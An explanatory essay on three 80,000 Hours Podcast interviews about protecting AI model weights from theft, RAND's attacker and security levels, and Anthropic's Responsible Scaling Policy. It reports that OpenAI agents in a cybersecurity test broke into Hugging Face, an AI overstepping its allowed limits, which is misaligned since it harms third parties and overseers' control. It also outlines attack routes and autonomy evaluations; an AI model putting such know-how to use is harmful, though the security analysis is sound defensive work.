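# Rob Wiblin and the 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI lab security and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

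## The interviews, and Nova DasSarma on security at Anthropic in 2022

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Rob Wiblin, who studied genetics and economics at the Australian National University, launched the podcast in 2017 and has hosted it since, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. Luisa Rodriguez later joined him as co-host. The podcast is now mainly about artificial intelligence.

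Three episodes cover whether AI companies can stop others from stealing their models, and whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would keep its own safety promises. Wiblin recorded the first on 31 March 2022 with Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at Anthropic, and it came out that June. Rodriguez interviewed Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND about who would want to steal a model, in an episode published on 1 August 2024. Wiblin recorded the third on 30 May 2024 with Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, and it came out on 22 August. In March 2025 the podcast published extracts from all three in a compilation, *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*.

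A thief would want the file containing an AI company's model weights, the billions of numbers that the company adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Security people call the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation exfiltration.

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy depends on security because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of those safeguards.

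### Why guard the weights, and from whom

At Anthropic, DasSarma built the computer systems on which the company trained its models and was responsible for security. Her first reason for guarding model weights was that they are expensive to produce but small. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, she describes the product of training as "a couple of gigabytes that costs millions to produce". A file that size fits on a memory stick. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours put the cost of a cutting-edge model higher, at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and added that the result might run on an ordinary laptop.

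Her second reason is that much AI research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for harm as well as good, so protecting code and weights matters more as models become more powerful. She did not elaborate, but Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did in a later episode, which 80,000 Hours included in the compilation. He explained that someone who steals a model gets it without having to train it, and can also train it further to remove whatever its makers did to make it behave.

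When Wiblin asked whom she was worried about, DasSarma named corporate espionage and foreign intelligence services, then motivated individuals inside the organisation. Wiblin had expected her to list ordinary criminals, but she had counted them as "corporate" because they act for profit. Her example was the group that had just broken into Microsoft and the login company Okta. They settled on individuals, criminals and states. Wiblin thought a respectable American company like Microsoft could be ruled out, since it would sooner buy access or hire away the staff than run a stolen model. DasSarma agreed, but said there can be little separation between criminals and states in some countries. These categories are rough (RAND later drew up five classes of attacker), but they are enough for her point that each step up the list costs the defender more.

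Wiblin had the impression that nobody could reliably stop a well-funded adversary from stealing data. DasSarma thought that was "kind of right". She said that a state she would not name had recently broken into phones through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Victims did not have to tap a link or open an attachment, because the phone processed the incoming file automatically. Such attacks exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the attacker knows about but the software's maker does not, so no patch exists. The defence, she said, would have been to give phones access to almost nothing, or to have no phones. Neither is easy to impose on an organisation above a certain size.

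The kind of attack DasSarma rated most effective is cheaper and needs no rare flaw. An attacker meets an employee at a party, becomes a friend, gets a tour of the building and plugs a USB stick into a computer. The employee doesn't need to be important. DasSarma said the people with the most access are often the hardest to fool, so an attacker will do better with someone in operations, or with a guard who connects to the company wifi. A company therefore cannot protect its weights just by training the few researchers who handle them.

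### Whether to train such models at all

Wiblin then asked whether, given this state of computer security, labs should avoid training models whose leak would be disastrous.

DasSarma did not dispute the premise, and said the difficulty of securing models is "one of the reasons why we wouldn't want to train such models". But she said people find capable models alluring and build them anyway, so she saw her job as developing the defences. In her view, a company that notices and disrupts an attack in progress has a better chance of "keeping things contained longer".

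This is candid, but it doesn't quite answer the question. On her account, whether a lab should train a given model depends on what others would do if it held back, and she offered no evidence about that beyond the general appeal of the technology. Any lab could make the same argument about the others. She returned to the idea later, when Wiblin raised the worry that safety-minded companies speed up AI in general. She thought that if enough senators shut the research down in the United States, it would continue and only the safety researchers would leave. That is a fair argument for having careful people in the field, but a weaker one for having them build the particular model that would be disastrous to lose, since they could also work on defences and wait.

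Wiblin put a harsher version of the argument to Karnofsky. Even if the greatest security effort in history raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, China might consider that a trivial sum, in which case the message ought to be not to train the model. Karnofsky could not see how that would work unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever. He also doubted that money would guarantee a successful theft, since really hard operations sometimes fail however well funded they are. And he thought a thief who needs several more months, or who runs a real risk of getting caught, is a smaller problem than one who needs a week. By the time the thief has the model, its maker may have a better one. Wiblin then admitted that he had been arguing against a position he held himself. The delay Karnofsky described is what DasSarma meant by "contained longer", and it is valuable only if somebody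 uses the time well.

DasSarma said bluntly in 2022 that if Anthropic were to produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and apply a wide range of skills) "in our kitchen", someone would steal it. She was more hopeful if AGI was further off, because there would then be years to build sturdier systems.

A listener had asked about the hackers who stole internal data in February 2022 from Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. DasSarma doubted that Nvidia could have prevented the theft. She said a company that large was lucky it had not happened sooner, and that it may have happened before without anybody finding out. She thought the theft was bad for safety on net, but she did not think it would help a rival very much. Competitors can already strip a chip with acid and look at the circuit under a microscope, she said. The hard part is manufacturing, which takes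 people with rare skills and a working software stack, and by the time a competitor catches up, Nvidia has moved on. Wiblin, who owned Nvidia stock, had checked the share price when the news broke and found that it had not moved.

This reassurance mostly doesn't apply to AI models. Someone who steals chip designs still has to manufacture the chips, which is very difficult, whereas a model's weights are a finished product that a thief can start using the same day.

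Wiblin concluded from the Nvidia case that we should often expect thieves to get anything so valuable and conspicuous. DasSarma accepted this more as a working assumption than as a forecast. She would not have put the odds above even that someone would, within a year, steal a piece of software from Hofvarpnir Studios, the nonprofit she had co-founded to give academic safety researchers computing power. But she said that developers who assume a bad actor will get what they build think harder about which capabilities to develop. This came closer to answering Wiblin's question about training than her direct reply did. She could not think offhand of any case of a stolen AI model, and supposed that any victim would have kept quiet.

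### The defences, and what each one costs

"The most secure system is the one that you never turn on," DasSarma said early in the conversation. Her advice is mostly about how much a company should restrict its systems for security, since defending against more threats makes it harder for staff to work together or try things quickly.

She would start by limiting who can access the weights directly and monitoring for unusual behaviour. If every employee is in San Francisco, an attempt to open files from Omaha should set off an alarm. Monitoring gets in people's way less than restricting access does, but it requires staff to do it. She thought the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had avoided an embarrassing break-in partly because it has people inspecting the traffic in and out of its networks. The agency can also send armed officers to an intruder's house,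 which a start-up can't do. She suggested that machine learning might take over some of the traffic inspection.

Staff should work on computers that the company owns and controls, ideally all of the same kind. Then, if someone opens a malicious file from an online seller on their personal laptop, only that laptop is compromised, and the attacker still has to take another step to reach anything important. The tradeoff is that the company decides which programs staff may install and which websites they may visit.

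She also wanted to do away with the trusted office network, where anyone who gets inside can access files. Google had pioneered the alternative, in which every request requires proof of who is making it. Single sign-on, which uses one login for many services, makes these repeated checks less tedious. Anthropic had an accidental advantage because it started during the pandemic with people working from home, so it had no common network to trust.

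DasSarma recommended cold storage for data that nobody currently needs. A lab accumulates checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and often leaves them online. It could instead encrypt them and move them to an archive that takes several hours to return a file and raises an alarm when anyone requests one. Wiblin had seen a video about an extreme case, the master keys that help secure the internet's naming system, which are kept in an underground vault with armed guards, a cage that blocks radio signals, and a lock that needs six of nine keyholders. DasSarma pointed out that those keys are tiny and rarely needed, unlike a model that answers customers' questions all day.

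The most extreme option is an isolated facility of the sort the US military uses for secret software. The building is shielded against radio signals, staff go through a metal detector, no outside device comes in and no code goes out. Programmers constantly rely on documentation and software packages from the internet, so the facility must keep its own copies and make sure that nobody has hidden a flaw in them. Work leaves the building as a finished product, which DasSarma pictured as a man carrying a briefcase full of disks, so this arrangement would not work for an online service. Even an isolated network can be breached. At the end of the interview, DasSarma told Wiblin that her favourite hack was Stuxnet, a malicious program that reached uranium centrifuges on a network with no outside connection, behind armed guards, and made them spin until they broke.

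As a compromise, she favoured developing in a more secure environment, without windows through which a camera could catch a password, and letting the inner system communicate with the outside only through a gatekeeper, a small and very carefully checked program that cleans whatever comes in. Wiblin summarised this by saying that we can keep some things secure most of the time, but only by massively reducing what they can do. That seems right, and it is awkward for an AI company, because it usually most wants to use the weights that are most worth stealing.

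DasSarma said less about Anthropic's own security arrangements, but she would not be surprised if the company one day had to restrict physical access to its models. Her team was short-staffed and could have taken on four or five more people immediately. She saw a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in making security systematic. She also warned that completing every step of a compliance audit does not protect an organisation from an adversary who doesn't care about those steps.

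### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

Wiblin had heard some people predict a security apocalypse, with AI finding flaws everywhere, and others reply that defenders would use the same AI to find and fix those flaws first. DasSarma called it a hard question but guessed that AI would probably make things better, because security researchers would have the models too. She thought models might also advance formal verification, which was her main long-term hope for security.

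Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, including those an attacker would construct to crash it or overwrite its memory, whereas testing only tries some inputs. It took a lot of labour, and in 2022 DasSarma could cite few examples besides microkernels, the small cores of some operating systems, which mostly academic groups had proved correct. She thought the technique would need "really significant advances in programming language theory" before it became a normal tool.

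Formal verification needed language models instead. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI suits the work because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones, so the model's mistakes do no harm and it can try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude had also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Verifying a single microkernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. By November, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thought it hard to deny that AI had made the technique mainstream. DasSarma's hope for formal verification had come true, sooner than her remark about theory suggested.

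The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 secure libraries" suggests. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explained, they apply to 239 particular ways into those libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, they show that the program will not crash or misuse memory, but not that it does what its users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observed in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For a company with weights to guard, the proofs help most against attacks like the iMessage one, which came in through code that handles files, but they do nothing about the friend from the party. DasSarma had said that "the last system to secure is humanity", and gave the example of the Okta break-in, where a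 spreadsheet contained the password to a password manager.

Attackers' tools were improving too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended range for the first time. By December the institute had built a much harder range, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the new range in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the range took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive had expected it to last a lot longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4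 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run cost about $50.

Those prices are relevant to another exchange from 2022, in which Wiblin wondered whether it was reassuring that people had so far made little criminal use of language models. DasSarma said this was because a thousand low-paid workers were cheaper and easier to train than a model. She expected abuse to grow once models could do what cheap labour could not. Breaking into a hardened network takes skill, and $168 would pay for little of a skilled person's time.

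The test conditions favored the models in some ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment of the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. That model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion here has its usual security meaning of slipping past a defender's monitoring, DasSarma's early advice to watch for the intruder still seems sound.

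I think the evidence as of December 2026 suggests that DasSarma's prediction that AI would help defenders on balance has not yet come true.

The defender has to prove or patch everything because an attacker needs only one way in, and DasSarma described unpatched software as extremely common. When Anthropic introduced its proofs, it said that the standard defences against cyberattacks "are no longer sufficient". Wiblin had come to a similar view by 2026, when he called Anthropic's Claude Mythos "a nightmare for computer security" in an 80,000 Hours episode. But DasSarma had allowed for "growing pains", and proofs have been cheap for only a few months. Her forecast could still come true if they spread to the software that companies run.

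DasSarma also worried about what a model might do from the inside. The day before the recording, the software company Salesforce had released a model that writes code, and she thought the industry's standard setup for running such code was poorly sealed. She told Wiblin that a new model should not be free to run arbitrary code on a machine that can reach the network. She saw a symmetry between keeping a model in and keeping a thief out, and thought AI developers could borrow from existing security practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was not involved, though it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems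 without human help.

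## Sella Nevo on who would steal model weights and how to stop them

DasSarma had sorted thieves roughly into individuals, criminals and states. Two years later, Sella Nevo presented a more detailed classification on the podcast, with head counts and budgets. Luisa Rodriguez hosted the interview, and Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published the transcript as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies, and had just led a study of how to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

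For that study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and drew on several hundred written sources. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government or the security industry. The team listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, most of which had happened somewhere. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to work, or because several experts vouched for secret cases. The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. Those ratings are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

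### Why the weights are the prize

Rodriguez would have guessed that a company's code or best algorithms mattered more than its weights. Nevo replied that the weights are the product of everything expensive about training. He cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and, as Karnofsky had noted, can train the model to stop refusing requests.

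Nevo and DasSarma differ on the size of model weights. She had spoken of a couple of gigabytes, while RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. The larger size helps defenders because so much data is hard to move unnoticed.

Rodriguez then asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo said whether that matters depends on what the thief wants. A country competing for the best models would care, though theft might still put it years ahead of where it would have been. Someone who wants to do "something terrible" would not care, because a model that can help make a bioweapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

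By late 2026 the gap between the best models and the free ones was small enough to weaken both halves of this answer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best model whose weights anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Someone who steals a released model therefore gains only months over someone who waits, though stealing an unreleased one would gain more. And if a comparable model will be free to download within half a year, guarding the weights only delays misuse, although Karnofsky's point about the value of delay still applies.

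Nevo's later work also gave more weight to Rodriguez's first guess. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, argued that some research ideas are in certain respects worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them in every model that follows. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit them but, unlike a terabyte of weights, an idea can leak in a conversation at a party.

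### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them; the numbers are for a single operation. (Nevo's head counts on the podcast were looser and, for the top classes, higher.)

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
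| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, and skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
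| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against each costs about the same. OC4 operations are routine for the most capable states, which can run more than 100 of them a year.

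Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and sensible logins. At SL2 it applies ordinary best practice everywhere and keeps weights on servers, not laptops, but it has no real defense against insiders. SL3 adds one, mainly by reducing the number of people and programs with access to the weights. At SL4 the company builds its most important protections into hardware because it no longer trusts software to provide them, and this slows everybody's work. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use.

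RAND defined SL1 as a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible, and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. A company's level depends on its weakest area, so excellent software security doesn't make up for careless hiring, because attackers can choose how to get in.

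### What makes the attacks hard to stop

Researchers find zero-days in hundreds of products every day, Nevo said, and the responsible ones tell the software's maker before anyone else. An attacker has to find a flaw before they do, which is hard for one person but much easier for an organisation with dozens of people looking. States can also cheat by making researchers report flaws to them, as China does with any researcher or organisation that has a footprint in the country. Nevo said the Chinese government passes these flaws to its own hackers. He thought AI companies were easier targets than most software firms because they rush to market and rely on sprawling, poorly audited code. Some standard tools even come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

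Intelligence agencies have sometimes known about whole methods, as well as single flaws, before academics did. Academics discovered a powerful code-breaking technique, differential cryptanalysis, in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the technique since the mid-1970s, and that the National Security Agency had known before that.

Attacks through suppliers are hard to stop because no company can inspect everything it buys. SolarWinds sold software that businesses use to manage their networks. In an operation that began in 2019, a group that Nevo linked to Russian foreign intelligence got into SolarWinds, probably through a reseller of Microsoft products, and tampered with the system that assembled its software. The developers' own code still looked clean, but customers received a version with a backdoor. About 18,000 organisations installed it by following the standard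 advice to keep software updated. The attackers picked out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO, and ran every intrusion by hand. They went undetected for about 14 months.

Attackers can learn what a computer is calculating without attacking its software, by measuring the power it draws, the heat it gives off or the noise it makes. Defenders have to think of each of these side channels in advance. Governments knew about another, stray electromagnetic signals, around the Second World War, about four decades before the first public paper on them.

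Cutting the network off from the internet doesn't solve the problem either, as Stuxnet showed. Whatever brings updates and training data in and takes the finished model out can also carry malicious code and stolen data. Nevo still recommended isolation because it makes an attack slower and much more laborious.

In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's weights without a break-in, by sending it many questions and studying the answers. Nevo said researchers had recovered one layer of some OpenAI models this way, but he knew of no case where anyone had recovered a whole frontier model. Some experts told his team that doing so would be trivial, and others that it was mathematically impossible. The best argument that it is impossible is that nobody can work out 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers.

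Nevo tried to reduce that number. Models still work reasonably well when they keep only 4 of every 16 bits. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which send each query to only some of their parts, and he supposed that a thief might manage with one part in eight. Together these reductions leave one thirty-second of the original, or about 310 billion bits. He put ChatGPT's output at 100 billion bits a day or more, so an attacker who secretly accounted for a tenth of it would collect enough in about a month, though he said a couple of months. This answers the objection that the weights are too large to extract through queries, but it doesn't show how to extract them. The one-in-eight reduction is also generous, since the experts are usually pieces of each layer that depend on the rest, not eight separate models. His comparison with SIM cards was a better argument. Phone companies once trusted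 the code that protected the cards, but researchers found a way to extract the secret key with some 50,000 queries, and within a few years they needed eight.

Distillation is easier, and developers do it all the time. The copier trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, and the weights don't need to match. The copy is usually somewhat worse. Distillation is hard to prevent because the copier uses the model the same way any customer does, but more heavily.

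### Fifty people trusted at 98%

According to Nevo, a spy service usually starts by learning what an employee already believes and inventing a story to match, rather than by offering cash. An employee who thinks AI should belong to everyone might meet a group claiming to want to share it, while one worried about safety might meet a supposed journalist asking what the model can do. The first favours are harmless but later become material for blackmail. Other states threaten people's families. Cuban intelligence did not need to deceive Ana Montes, who openly opposed American policy in Central America. After it approached her, she passed it secrets from inside US intelligence from 1985 to 2001.

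Nevo doubted that the head of any AI company has 50 employees whom they could trust, with 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. But suppose one did, and gave all 50 full access. The chance that every one of them stays honest is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So there is about a 64% chance of at least one leak. (Nevo's figures were close to these, at 37% and "almost two-thirds".) With 10 people, the chance that all stay honest is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the risk of a leak falls to 18%.

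Multiplying like this assumes independence, meaning that knowing whether one person would leak doesn't help predict whether another would. That is doubtful for colleagues who share a culture, a boss and perhaps a grievance. If they tend to be tempted together, leaks cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than 64%. In the extreme case where all 50 would leak or none would, it is 2%. If instead no two people would ever both leak, it would be 100%. The case for a short list doesn't depend on independence, because with 10 people the risk can't exceed 20% however their choices are connected.

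The 98% reliability figure is also somewhat doubtful. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought most serious about security. If each of 200 people were 98% reliable, the chance of a leak would also be 98%. But both leaks he discussed involved models that their owners barely guarded. Meta was giving its 2023 model Llama to almost anyone who asked, and planned to release it anyway. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's clients posted the company's Miqu model online, and Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company. Perhaps real thefts stay secret, or few people have faced a serious attempt to recruit them, or lab employees are much more than 98% reliable. To keep the risk for 200 people down to 10%, each would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

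The same multiplication helps the defender when a thief has to beat several protections in a row, an approach called defence in depth. If each of three layers stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. An attacker with one or two zero-days still has to find a way past the remaining layers, but one with 50 or 100 may already know of a flaw in most of the products in the way. If each layer then stops only one attempt in ten, 73% of attempts get past all three.

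The layers of defense also aren't fully independent, which here hurts the defender, because an attacker can use one stockpile of software flaws to get through several layers at once. RAND asked for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Even eight such layers would let 43% of attempts through if each failed nine times in ten. Adding layers helps much more if some don't depend on software, such as a guard who searches people on the way out.

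### The defences Nevo wanted

His first recommendation was to gather every copy of the weights into one system that controls and records access. He did not think AI labs had fully done even this. Next, he recommended reducing the number of people who can read the weights in full. Labs object, with some reason, that hundreds of developers and researchers need the weights to do their jobs.

Nevo answered the objection by proposing more limited kinds of access. A customer who chats with a model is already using its weights, but only in a limited way. Staff could likewise work through programs that security experts have checked. Those who need to run their own code could do so on a secure server that returns no more than, say, 100 bits per second. That is about as much as a person can take in, he said, and at that rate it would take about 2,500 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. The few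 who need to handle the weights freely would work in a secured room and take nothing out. The experts argued heatedly over the output limit. Some thought it was very useful and caused little disruption, while others thought it was ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

They agreed far more about confidential computing. Companies already encrypt data when they store it or send it, but they normally have to decrypt it to use it, and a thief can wait until then to steal it. With confidential computing, the key exists only inside a protected part of the hardware, which decrypts the weights there and runs only approved code. Nevo was enthusiastic about the technique, which RAND put at SL4, but warned against treating it as a complete solution. In 2024 the only AI chip that supported it came with no claim that it resisted physical tampering. The technique also does nothing to stop distillation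 or extraction, since people can still query the model.

Nevo's third defence was to hire a talented outside team to try to steal the weights, without warning the security staff, because nobody can prove from first principles that a whole company is secure. No such red team can match a state's budget, so he would compensate by giving it some passwords, a description of the defences, and a few cards that each count as a zero-day. If the team succeeds, the company can't dismiss the result because a real attacker would have had no cards. He would also tie the team's pay to success, including success at going unnoticed.

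### Whether anyone can stop a top state

Nevo's experts disagreed most about OC5. A few claimed that standard industry practice would stop even the best state operations, while others said that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought known breaches showed that the first group was plainly wrong. He said the second view "slightly overstates it", because countries have failed to get some secrets they wanted. He was slightly more hopeful than DasSarma, who had more or less accepted that nobody could reliably stop a well-funded adversary. Nevo told Rodriguez that although perfect security doesn't exist, security can be improved, and each improvement reduces the number of organisations able to attack.

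Those surviving secrets show that a top state can fail to steal something, but not that an AI company could stop one. An AI company has to serve its model to millions of customers, so it can't keep almost everyone out, as a vault can. The public record is also a poor guide, since several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the attacks by top states they knew of had never become public.

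### Where the labs stood in 2025 and 2026

A year after the interview, Nevo was still unimpressed by AI companies' security plans. He wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't cover theft by insiders or crime syndicates, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He blamed incentives, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for strong security.

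Anthropic went further in 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This takes advantage of the files' large size and is close to what Nevo had recommended. This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not extend to defense against the states in OC4 and OC5. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, put the frontier companies as a group at about SL3.

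The same article says that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access meant for a contractor. Using a model on its owner's servers is very different from having the file, because the owner can still cut the user off. The incident still supports Nevo's warning about suppliers, and it happened at a company with more than 100 security controls.

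Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credited distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, with part of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models came close to leading American ones on several tests while using far less computing power. This shows how much distillation can do, though it doesn't establish that DeepSeek copied a competitor without permission.

Attackers have meanwhile become cheaper to equip. RAND classifies attackers by their number of people and their budget, and the $168 break-in at the AI Security Institute, on an undefended network, fits an OC1 budget. A lab that reached SL3 against the criminals of 2024 may need stronger security to stop criminals in 2027.

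The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, who are drafting a standard for SL5. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center for running models, but not training them, that engineers could build now with proven technology. It would have limited outside connections, fixed software and few people allowed in, so RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

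## Nick Joseph on how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to work

Nevo's defences cost money and slow people down, so a company has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic tried to settle this in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2024 Wiblin discussed the policy with Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training. Joseph managed more than 40 people working on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. He warns in the 80,000 Hours transcript that the policy is "not my direct role". Colleagues had designed it and he had to train models under it, so he could describe well how it affected the people it constrained, but he didn't remember all of its details.

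### From a test result to a safeguard

The first version of the policy took effect in September 2023 and covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model (Anthropic, 2023). Joseph said the policy could not cover slower effects on society, such as job losses, because nobody can design a test for them.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous knowledge, but the information they give is either unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic put Claude 2 and later Claude 3 at this level. ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse,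 or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained any ASL-3 model. Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, so it could not study them the way biosafety experts study existing germs.

Joseph used the term "red lines" for the capabilities that Anthropic said no model should have until the next level's safeguards were ready. One example was the ability to help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. A direct test for that ability would come too late, because Anthropic would already have trained any model that passed. So Anthropic tests for something easier, which Joseph called a yellow line.

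If a model crosses a yellow line and the next level's safeguards exist, Anthropic turns them on and continues training. If they don't exist, it pauses training and investigates. If the test was too easy, Anthropic writes a better one, updates the policy with its board's approval, and resumes training. If the model really is close to a red line, training stays paused until the safeguards are ready. If the model has already crossed the red line, Anthropic locks down the weights and senior staff decide whether to delete them.

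Some safeguards have to be in place before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model, because somebody could steal the weights of even an unreleased model. These are mostly security measures against criminals, terrorists and industrial spies (in RAND's terms, attackers up to about OC3). Others have to be in place before anyone uses the model. World-class experts must spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get serious help from the model, and fail. If Anthropic adds a new way of using the model, such as letting customers train it further, the experts have to test that too.

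A model's refusals count in this second kind of test, but they don't affect the model's level. Anthropic assumes a thief could train the refusals away for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

### The tests on Claude 3

Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Joseph followed the tests closely because his training schedule depended on the results, though he did not run them himself. To test for biological weapons risk, Anthropic started with multiple-choice questions, since a model that does badly on them probably can't help much. Anthropic then compared how well people did on relevant tasks with Claude and with a search engine. To test autonomy, Anthropic gave the model computing tasks such as spreading a program to undefended machines or secretly changing how another language model behaves.

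Wiblin remembered the autonomy threshold as succeeding half the time, and Joseph could not recall the exact figure. The written rule is considerably more cautious than Wiblin thought. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it crosses the yellow line if it passes half of the tasks. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only one time in 15 has about an even chance of passing a task:

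1 − (14/15)^10 ≈ 0.50

Joseph explained that a low success rate matters because once a model succeeds occasionally, its developer can reward the successes and make them more common. Going from 10% to 70% is therefore often easier than going from 0% to 10%.

Part of Joseph had found the exercise "kind of silly", because Claude 3 was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been available for a long time without causing a catastrophe. But he wanted Anthropic to make its mistakes while their consequences were small.

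### The safety buffer in numbers

Anthropic can't test a model continuously, so it has to decide how much a model may improve between tests. It measures this in effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in method. If a new technique achieves the same result with half the computing, a training run that uses it counts double. The 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model they have already trained. (Anthropic later changed this to six months because, as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes it, the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.)

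Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model at the yellow line would need six times as much effective compute to reach the red line. Suppose the yellow line is at 100 units and the red line at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test isn't due until 396 units, when the model is almost four times past the yellow line. The remaining margin is:

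600 ÷ 396 ≈ 1.5

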